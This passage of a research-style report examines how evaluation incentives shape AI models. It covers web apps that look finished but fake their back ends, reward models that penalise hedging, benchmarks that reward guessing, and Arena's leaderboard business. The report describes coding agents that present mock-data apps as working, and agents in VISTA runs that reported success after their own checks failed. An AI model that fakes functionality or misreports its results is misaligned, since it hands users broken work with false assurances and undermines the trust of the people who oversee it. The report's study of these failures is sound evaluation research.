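GPT-5 scored appearance from a screenshot, including how well the page matched the request. For the interaction score, an AI agent tried up to three elements of the page, such as buttons, and counted how many responded correctly. The results on the team's own benchmark were:

| Stage | 4B model: screenshot score | 4B model: working interactions | 7B model: screenshot score | 7B model: working interactions |
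|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3 | 0.67 | 46.3 | 0.38 |
| After imitation | 78.1 | 0.62 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.9 | 1.04 | 81.2 | 0.94 |

Imitation made the smaller model's pages look better but slightly reduced the number of working interactions, the only case in which function got worse. After reinforcement learning, both models were better than the originals in both appearance and working interactions. Errors in code for charts also fell, from 13% to 9% in the smaller model and from 22% to 9% in the larger one.

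This is good evidence that a heavy emphasis on appearance doesn't have to harm function, but the reward also covered working buttons and valid code. When Xiao and colleagues removed those two rewards, the smaller model reached only 0.71 working interactions. That variant also judged appearance from the code instead of from screenshots, so it doesn't show what rewarding screenshots alone would do.

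The finished 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on screenshots than GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, 81.9 to 81.0. It may partly have learned to make pages that GPT-5 rates highly, since GPT-5 judged the screenshots in both training and testing. But GPT-5's pages had more working interactions, 1.37 to 1.04, a difference that someone choosing between the models by screenshot would miss.

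## Generated web apps that look finished but do not work

To find out whether a generated web app works, someone has to check parts of it that don't appear in a screenshot or screen recording.

### What happens when someone places an order

Suppose a customer buys a €40 lamp from an online shop. They click "Place order", watch a spinning wheel and read "Thank you! Your order number is 1042." The button, the wheel and the message all belong to the front end, the part of an app that runs in the browser.

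The order depends on the back end, a program on the shop's server, and the database, where the shop keeps its records. The browser sends a request to the server, which looks up the price in the database because a customer could tamper with a price sent from the browser. The server then checks the stock, charges the card through a payment company, saves the order and reduces the stock by one. If two people try to buy the last lamp at the same moment, the server must reject one of the orders.

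An online shop with no back end can look exactly like a working one to the customer. Its code might contain a dozen invented products, keep the cart in the browser's memory and display a thank-you message after a one-second pause. Programmers often use invented data, called mock data, to design a page before the back end exists. This becomes a problem when a model presents the page as finished. The shop's owner would notice when no orders arrived, but someone watching a one-shot demo would not.

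A model can also fake a single step in an otherwise working app. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts a promotional code. The app calculates a 20% discount and displays "Discount applied!" but never shows or saves the new total.

### Checking the database log

Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FullStack-Agent*, introduced a benchmark called FullStack-Bench to catch these fakes. It contains 101 requests for websites and three kinds of test:

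- In 647 front-end tests, an AI agent uses the site in a browser.
- In 604 back-end tests, an agent sends requests straight to the server and examines the replies.
- In 389 database tests, a language model looks at the column names and first five rows of every table to see whether the required data is there.

During the front-end and back-end tests, the benchmark also collects the database log, which records what the app reads and writes. An app passes only if the log matches the action, so an app that shows a thank-you message without adding an order to the database fails. When people checked 200 results of each kind, they agreed with at least 90% of them.

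Lu and colleagues compared their own system, FullStack-Dev, with five other coding agents. All six ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model. The front-end scores below include the log check, and the back-end scores appear with and without it.

| System | Front end | Back end, no log check | Back end, with log check | Database | Appearance (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 64.7% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 3.72 |
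| WebGen-Agent | 56.0% | 67.2% | 39.6% | 62.0% | 3.63 |
| OpenHands | 40.4% | 64.9% | 35.8% | 72.5% | 2.66 |
| Qwen-Code | 36.2% | 59.3% | 25.8% | 68.4% | 2.40 |
| Bolt.diy | 20.3% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 1.96 |
| TDDev | 21.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 1.96 |

The five other agents tended to build only a front end unless told otherwise. The researchers therefore gave them a prompt that asked for a back end whenever a site needed changing data, supplied the database's name and password, and banned mock data. The agents still often used mock data. About two fifths of WebGen-Agent's apparent back-end successes, and about three quarters of TDDev's, no longer counted once they had to be confirmed in the log. In a sample of back-end failures, 34% had a server that returned a plausible reply without using the database, and another 33% lacked the requested function.

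### Controls in the right place that do nothing

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models newer than Qwen3-Coder. In *VISTA*, they gave 14 coding systems professional designs for complete apps, with pictures of every page and written requirements. An automated test gave each control in the design, such as a button or text field, two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether it was in the right place and one for whether it worked.

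Across ten web apps, the 14 systems averaged 0.642 for placement and 0.543 for behavior, and 13 of them scored lower on behavior. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little by itself, and the rankings are more informative. GPT-6 Astra ranked first for placement (0.756) but tenth for behavior (0.505). Someone who chose the system whose pages most closely matched the design would have picked one of the weaker systems for working controls.

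Guo and colleagues also report that 90.1% of the web apps they audited had at least one control that didn't respond. This sounds worse than it is, because the designs average about 325 annotated controls each. If each control in a 200-control app had a 99% chance of working, the app would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that didn't.

Some agents also gave misleading reports of their work. In 8.3% of runs, the agent reported success after one of its own checks had failed. In 73%, it skipped the page-by-page review that its instructions required.

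### Vibe Code Bench

Many people who build apps this way never read the code. They describe what they want, try the result and ask for changes, a practice known as vibe coding. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can serve these users. It contains 100 descriptions of apps in everyday language, including a habit tracker and a tool for approving purchases, and divides the required features into 964 browser workflows. A workflow for a social network might be to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out.

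Each model had up to five hours to build each app, with access to a database, a login system, and test versions of email and payment services. An AI agent then clicked through each workflow, which passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded. In March 2026 the best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of workflows on the 50 apps reserved for the final test. It averaged 71% on apps that needed no outside services but 30% on the seven that needed both email and payments.

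Broken back ends explain only part of the failures. Among failed workflows in apps that started, 46.7% lacked a requested feature. About 37% had largely back-end problems, including 20.4% that involved logins or user roles and 14.8% in which the app blocked a permitted action, most often because of badly configured database permissions. Only 1.9% fell into the category for incorrect data and back-end logic.

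The benchmark could also miss some apps that only appear to work. Its agent sees what a user sees and does not inspect the database, so an app that stores data only in the browser could pass a workflow that stays on one page. Tran and colleagues did not measure security or visual design.

Success at repairing existing code did not reliably predict these results. MiniMax M2.5 was 2.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench, which tests bug fixes in existing projects, but 42.7 points behind on Vibe Code Bench. *ViBench* (2026) similarly reports that some open-weight models that did well on SWE-bench failed completely on up to 40% of whole apps.

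### Faults that a quick try does not reveal

Even someone who tries an app may miss its faults. Vir and colleagues had three systems (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable) each make four apps, then add a feature, reorganize the code and change a feature. They checked each version against expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

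Several of these faults appeared only after a reload or a further request. In an image gallery, all three systems saved a user's favorites by their position on the page, so the hearts could be on different pictures after a reload. In a speaker schedule, a rule limiting each person to one slot disappeared when the user asked for something else. Lovable's schedule lost all its data on reload. The study was small and required plain JavaScript without the usual frameworks, so it is better evidence of which kinds of fault occur than of how often they occur.

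Security flaws are harder still to notice. Suppose a shop shows a customer's order at a URL ending in the order number, 1042. The page looks the same whether or not the server checks who is asking, but without the check, anyone can change the number to 1043 and read a stranger's home address. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 publicly available web apps that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely. It found 1,186 security flaws, about two thirds of them critical or high in severity, and 91% of the apps had at least one. One healthcare site exposed a large amount of customer information.

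AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports. The researchers removed duplicates, tested whether attackers could exploit the remaining flaws, and reviewed the surviving reports by hand. The count is therefore much more reliable than an ordinary scanner's output. But 91% is hard to interpret without the rate for similar sites written by people, who also make these mistakes.

### What else could cause weak back ends

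None of these studies measured shares, votes or clicks. They show that generated apps often look better than they work, but not that virality is the reason. There are at least four other explanations.

One explanation is that users ask for too little. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe their own experience of building prototypes with AI. Generic requests produced polished designs and extra "fancy" features, while the generated requirements often left out security and reliability. Vague requests probably explain many front-end-only apps, since a model asked for "a shop" can't tell whether the user wants a mockup or a working store. They can't explain the results on FullStack-Bench, where the prompt required a back end for sites with changing data. Deng and colleagues found that prompts asking for production-ready software reduced vulnerabilities but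 did not eliminate them.

Missing credentials are another plausible cause. In an ordinary chat, a model has no password for the user's database and no account with a payment company, so mock data may be the only way to fill a page. But missing credentials can't be the whole problem, because the FullStack-Bench agents had a database and its password, and the models in Vibe Code Bench had working test services. Connecting to a service can be difficult even with the right password. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), weaker models often got stuck configuring the front end to reach the back end.

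The training data might also contain too much front-end code. Browsers download a site's front-end code, while the back-end code stays on the server, so an imbalance in public data is likely, though none of these studies measured it. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 10,000 worked examples based on real projects with both a front end and a back end, and its back-end score rose from 38.7% to 48.2%. But its front-end score rose almost as much, from 37.2% to 46.9%, so the result isn't evidence of a particular shortage of back-end examples.

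In a related experiment, the researchers trained the same model on 2,000 examples that AI had generated directly from website requests, without a real project to copy. The model's back-end score rose from 45.5% to 50.7% without the log check but fell from 38.7% to 33.6% with it. The model had become better at making sites appear to have a back end and worse at building one. No audience had chosen the examples, so imitation alone may be enough to produce convincing fakes, though the changes are modest and come from one training run.

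The best-supported explanation is that hidden parts are hard to check automatically. FullStack-Dev includes a tool that starts the server, sends it a request and shows the agent the reply and any error messages. When Lu and colleagues removed that tool, the back-end score fell from 77.8% to 57.9%, while the front-end score fell by less than three points. WebGen-Agent, which gets feedback by looking at the site and clicking through it, scored nearly as well as FullStack-Dev for appearance but only about half as well on the back end. The two systems differ in other ways, including how they divide the work, but they used the same model.

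Similarly, in Vibe Code Bench, models that used a browser more often while building, presumably to test their own work, scored higher (a correlation of 0.72 across 16 models). This is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes a tool, because better models may simply test more.

Automated checks can also be expensive and unreliable. When *Vibe Code Bench* compared AI testers with human ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the humans on 86% of steps and GPT-5.2 on 36%. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, estimated that testing one app costs $10 to $20, often more than generating it. At $15 each, testing 100,000 practice apps during training would cost $1.5 million. Cheaper checks let fake features through. When Lu and colleagues filtered their training examples, a server reply earned full marks for back-end function if it reported success and contained some data,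 and a made-up reply can do both.

This explanation resembles the claim about virality, because in both cases models improve at whatever someone can easily see. But here an automated test or a busy engineer checks the output, and the gap would exist even if nobody shared a demo.

Audience approval could still widen the gap. Voters like polished sites, so a company that trained on their votes without testing the back end would reward polish. Krishnan noticed that apps from the Chinese models Qwen and GLM worked surprisingly well in late 2025 but mostly had no styling, and speculated that no human preference data had steered these models toward such apps. If that is right, Qwen3-Coder's use of mock data in FullStack-Bench is evidence against audience approval as the main cause. But Krishnan's explanation is a guess based on spot checks, and the two tests may have used different Qwen models.

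### Is the gap closing?

Models now build working apps much more reliably than they did in March. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vibe Code Bench with 83.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with March's 61.8% because, since November 23, a workflow passes only if every step succeeds. Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, also corrected faulty tests and added a second AI judge to review failures. The new grading lowered scores overall, so the real improvement is probably larger than the 22-point difference.

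The gains extend to cheap models. Muse Ember scored 64% at about five cents per app, while GPT-5.3-Codex cost almost $12 per app in March. MiniMax-M4 is now only seven points behind the leader. Even so, an online shop with 84% of its functions working isn't ready to accept payments, and no model consistently produces apps that pass every test.

Models do less well on qualities that only an experienced programmer would notice. The coding company Cognition tests these qualities with FrontierCode, in which models change existing projects instead of building new apps. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain and defined which changes they would accept, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and other changes earn points for correctness and design.

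Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter requirements and larger tasks than the previous version, with 89% more lines of code in the average reference solution. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because changes can earn partial credit, a score of 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would accept nearly half of a model's changes.

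Companies therefore now have public tests for several hidden qualities. It is less clear what they train on, because you can't tell from a benchmark score which rewards produced it. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle, since Vals AI's new grader costs about $2 per app. At that price, testing those 100,000 practice apps would cost about $200,000 instead of $1.5 million.

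## Confident answers and honest uncertainty

People usually notice eventually when a web app is broken, but someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a drug dose may never find out that the answer was wrong. The only warning can be the doubt the model expresses. That warning is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated even though it made 25 mistakes, and a user who checks only the second group will find 20 of them. Another model gives the same 100 answers but assigns 95% confidence to each. Its accuracy is also 75%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and its confidence scores don't help the user choose which answers to check.

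Two pressures could produce the second model, and only the first involves an audience signal. People who choose between answers may prefer the confident one, so training on their choices would teach a model to sound sure. Accuracy tests may also give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing even if human voters don't.

### Surge AI's audit of Arena votes

The data company Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are

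round: π × 4.5² ≈ 64 square inches, rectangular: 9 × 13 = 117 square inches.

If the pans are equally deep, the rectangular one holds 84% more batter. The losing answer pointed out the difference. In another example, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, and the losing one placed it correctly.

Surge AI concludes that confidence beats accuracy on Arena. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells human evaluation and competes with Arena. It also published little about its method, leaving out how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them and whether it counted ties as disagreements.

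Surge AI's sample is large enough for a margin of error of about 4 points, but the rate at which its reviewers disagreed with voters is still surprisingly high. A reviewer who flipped a coin would disagree with about half of the votes if each were a simple choice between two answers. In Search Arena, experts who rechecked votes agreed with 68%, excluding ties. Surge AI's reviewers may have applied a stricter standard, or the sample may have been unusual. A disagreement also doesn't mean that the voter chose a false answer, and a vote doesn't show whether the voter was swayed by confidence. The cake-pan example is good evidence that an obviously wrong answer can win, but not of how often that happens or why.

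### Wrong answers and refusals

A controlled experiment can separate confidence from the other differences between answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer*, had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 responses to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct, and some were hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Both kinds were two short sentences without any hedging. Four of the five groups also saw refusals, either two or four out of 18. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were approximately:

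| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Hallucination | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 responses | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 responses | 1.4 | not asked |

People were much more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. Giving a brief reason for refusing, such as not having found enough relevant information, helped when refusals were rare but had no significant effect when they were more common.

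This doesn't mean that people prefer answers they know to be false. Participants rated the hallucinations near the middle of the accuracy scale, so they were probably unsure about many of them, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The refusals also offered neither a tentative answer nor a place to look for one. When asked afterwards about AI systems in general, participants mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.1 out of 5).

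Refusals did not significantly change how people rated the system as a whole. This suggests that the effect of feedback on training depends on when a company asks for it. A thumbs-up button below each answer would penalize refusals heavily, whereas a question at the end of the session might not penalize them at all. However, participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave higher ratings to the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so a company that tried to please them would give more guesses to people who are less able to spot the wrong ones.

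### Hedged answers

The evidence is more favorable to honest uncertainty when a model gives its best guess and also admits that it is unsure. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%.

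No real model's uncertainty matches its errors exactly. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 29 of the 42 fell on wrong turns, and the effects were no longer statistically significant. Acceptance of correct turns fell by about as much as acceptance of wrong ones. With so few hedged turns, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, but the comparison suggests that hedging helps mainly when the model is well calibrated.

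*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people judged a factual claim or an opinion, read an AI response and then judged the same statement again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty increased trust and satisfaction.

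Some ways of displaying uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made users agree with the AI more often. Showing it for the whole answer didn't increase agreement but made users less confident in their own answers. Showing it for the relations stated in an answer led users to do less checking of their own, such as searching the internet.

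These studies measured acceptance, belief and agreement, so they can't show which answer would win a vote. The best evidence on that question is an older paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which examined the human choices in datasets used for preference training. Raters penalized hedges but did not favor emphatic wording such as "I'm certain". Training a model on such choices would therefore discourage it from saying "I think" but not encourage it to add "definitely".

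### Reward models that dislike hedging

Reward models have shown a stronger version of the same bias. The one tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Preference-trained models used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while models without that training used more hedges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that preference-trained models were consistently overconfident on five sets of questions, and that every reward model tested favored answers with a high confidence score.

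The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a major reward-model leaderboard. They wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should rank the four possible cases in this order:

correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct.

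This order makes hedging worthwhile when a model is unsure. Suppose a direct correct answer earns a reward of 1, a hedged correct answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer 0.4 and a direct wrong answer 0. If a model is right with probability p, its expected reward is p for answering directly and 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) for hedging, so it should hedge whenever p is below two thirds. But all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. If a reward model also scores hedged correct answers below direct ones, hedging always lowers the expected reward, however unsure the model is. When Fein and colleagues hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

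Much of this bias turned out to be easy to remove. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged and for direct answers, and took the difference as the direction p that represents hedging. They scaled p to length 1 and subtracted its contribution:

corrected h = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the correction removes the component of h along p. The reward models then favored hedges on wrong answers more, but still preferred direct answers when they could identify the right answer. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

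A related correction for stated confidence levels had to be applied more carefully. In one reward model, it raised the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but at the same strength it lowered that correlation in another from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so they don't know how much either correction would improve a language model's calibration.

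AI judges, which often replace human raters, have a less consistent bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of them marked down hedged answers, though larger models were less affected by the wording. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that in a widely used set of ratings by GPT-4V, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. Those answers were about pictures, and the most common of the reported hedges was "suggests". In a sentence such as "the umbrellas suggest that it is raining", that word expresses an inference more than uncertainty, so the judge may have been rewarding richer descriptions.

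Training on people's choices therefore plausibly makes models overconfident, but the evidence is incomplete. The before-and-after comparisons date from 2024, and the tests of newer reward models did not involve training a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of internal components and improved calibration considerably by altering only ten of them. It suggests post-training as a possible cause but studied only models that had already been post-trained.

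### Why guessing pays on accuracy tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a second explanation for confident answers, one that doesn't depend on an audience. It argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its argument with text prediction, the first stage of training. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. By the paper's calculation, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could then teach it to say "I don't know" in those cases, but accuracy tests discourage this.

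Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, abstain: 0.

If wrong answers lose no points, guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses 3,650 birthdays would score about ten points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" would score none.

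Companies use test scores to choose training data, methods and models, so this reward for guessing can influence a model even if nobody trains on the test itself. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems would reward guessing directly if wrong answers and abstentions both earned zero. In both cases the preference for guessing comes from the scoring rule, so replacing every Arena voter with a careful expert would not change it.

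OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first four rows below come from the post, and the last two apply a penalty for each wrong answer:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
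| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than OpenAI's more cautious model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI still released the cautious model, so a company can evidently resist the incentive to favor higher accuracy scores. Placing much of the blame on benchmarks also suits OpenAI, since a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training without waiting for benchmarks to change.

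### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how sure a model must be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model is 90% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75%, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, the same as for abstaining. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

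Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that the American SAT once used. Telling the model the penalty in the question is new, and it lets the model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when mistakes are serious. A single hidden penalty would favor whichever model happened to have the level of caution that suited it.

In a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows average scores before and after adding the safeguard:

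| Model | Accuracy only, no scoring rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but a company that measured only accuracy would have rejected it each time. Applying the penalty would have reversed all four decisions.

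Telling the models about the penalty helped but did not make them cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. Better use of stated confidence might help, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's reported confidence is a better guide to whether it will keep its answer than to whether the answer is right.

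The proposal is limited because users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model that follows stated thresholds well may still misjudge an ordinary request. The scoring also treats every response as right, wrong or an abstention, which leaves out hedged guesses. And a model can have a low error rate while being too cautious. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

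### Which benchmarks penalize errors

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench and the expert-level exam HLE, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions might lead the judge to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, but companies often advertise only the accuracy figure.

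Some newer measures subtract points for wrong answers. The net score in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 takes off one point for each, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, also penalizes wrong answers and reports a hallucination rate. This rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

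The blog Live in the Future listed these rates in May 2026 as 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% and abstained on 6%. It would score about 20 out of 100 if each error lost one point, and about −54 if each lost three. All three companies have since released newer models. But the differences are large for models that competed closely at the time, which suggests that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

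These rates can't show why GPT-5.5 guesses. It might have learned to guess from users who dislike refusals, from accuracy-based rewards, or from both. To separate the two causes, a developer could train copies of one model with and without human preference data, and with and without a penalty for errors, then compare their calibration.

### Reports on finished work

AI agents can also be overconfident when they report on their own work. In some VISTA runs, agents reported success despite a failed check. The user then gets a broken app and a false assurance that it works.

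Benchmarks that check only the finished work don't discourage false claims of success. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's code but doesn't score the accompanying message. An agent that submits a broken repair gets zero whether it admits that it couldn't fix the problem or says the problem is solved. Users might even prefer the false claim until they run the code, though VISTA did not measure their reactions.

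The penalty formula could cover these reports too. A working repair would earn 1 point, an admitted failure 0, and a false claim of success −3. Claiming success would then raise an agent's expected score only if its confidence that the code worked was above 75%, and running another test before reporting would become worth the effort.

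## Leaderboard competition and what customers pay for

A company can decide how much it cares about an audience, but it doesn't control how its competitors respond or how models are scored on a public leaderboard. Arena sets the scoring rules for much of the industry, and it now earns its money from companies it ranks.

### How Arena became a business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how the site's users respond to models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that sales reached an annual rate of $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Each figure projects the pace of sales at that time over a full year. The income is less secure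 than subscriptions because customers pay only for what they use. In October, Arena announced that investors had valued it at $3.1 billion.

In a January 2026 press release, LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve models for "production use cases and user preferences". The research firm Sacra notes that Arena earns more when a customer runs more tests, votes and prompts through the site. Arena therefore has a financial reason to welcome more testing, probably including tests of private variants. A competitor, Design Arena, sells AI companies private evaluations, preference data and launch-day comparisons. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's sales reached an annual rate of $60 million in July 2026.

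Arena ranks its own customers, which is a conflict of interest. The TechCrunch podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raised this with Arena's founders because they take money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the reporting shows that Arena has raised a score for a paying company, and getting caught doing so would ruin the ranking its business depends on. Arena also has a less obvious conflict that is harder to avoid. It ranks developers by what users like and sells them information about those preferences, so it gains when the industry treats votes as a goal.

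In October 2026, Arena described a way to train models to rank higher on its own leaderboard. The method trains image generators on 5 million Arena votes together with explicit scoring criteria, and it lifted an open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, they had to rely on an AI judge to evaluate it, whereas this result comes from the public ranking. The scoring criteria supplied part of the reward, so the votes alone don't explain the gain. Still, any developer with enough votes now has good reason to expect that training on them will raise its models' rankings.

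However, votes are probably a small part of what developers buy for training. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that hire people to help refine models. By spring 2026, two of those companies, Mercor and Handshake, each had annualized revenue of about $1 billion from such work. Together, they earned roughly 20 times as much as Arena did in June. Revenue is a crude measure of influence, though, because experts charge for their time and Arena's visitors vote for free.

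### A model of competing developers

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat the whole industry as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and creative writing. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a competitor, minus what it spends:

u_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(Σ_k x_ik).

Here N is the number of developers, x_ik is what developer i invests in skill k, and θ_ik is the resulting ability. The first sum is over all other developers j. The function σ converts a difference in ability into a chance of winning, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights w_k, which sum to 1, set how much each skill counts in the evaluation, and c is the cost of the total investment.

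Suppose coding has a weight of 0.7 and writing 0.3. A developer that leads its only competitor by one unit in coding and trails by one unit in writing wins

0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% ≈ 59%

of contests, before subtracting costs. Trading some writing ability for the same amount of coding ability would raise that figure, because coding counts for more.

Raman and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own investments. If all developers turn investment into ability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same mix of skills. If one is much more efficient at improving coding and another at improving writing, they can specialize. But in one of the paper's examples, two developers with very different strengths end up with almost the same mix, because both respond to the same weights.

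### A crowded top with lasting differences

To see whether real developers behave like this, Raman and colleagues used Arena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, focusing on eight categories. When a company released a new model, it tended to improve most in the categories where it had trailed furthest behind its best competitor. A deficit 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this could be chance, since an unluckily low score is usually followed by a higher one, but the researchers found that noise alone didn't explain the pattern.

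The top of the ranking also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so large companies entering more models doesn't fully explain the crowding.

Even so, developers kept some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average level from the scores to find what each developer was unusually good or bad at. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the result was either positive in every quarter or negative in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always better at creative writing than its overall strength would predict. If each quarter were an independent coin flip, one would expect no such streaks among 104 combinations. The quarters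 aren't independent, because a company's best model can stay the same for months, but 29 is far too many to be due to chance. The differences have become smaller in more recent quarters.

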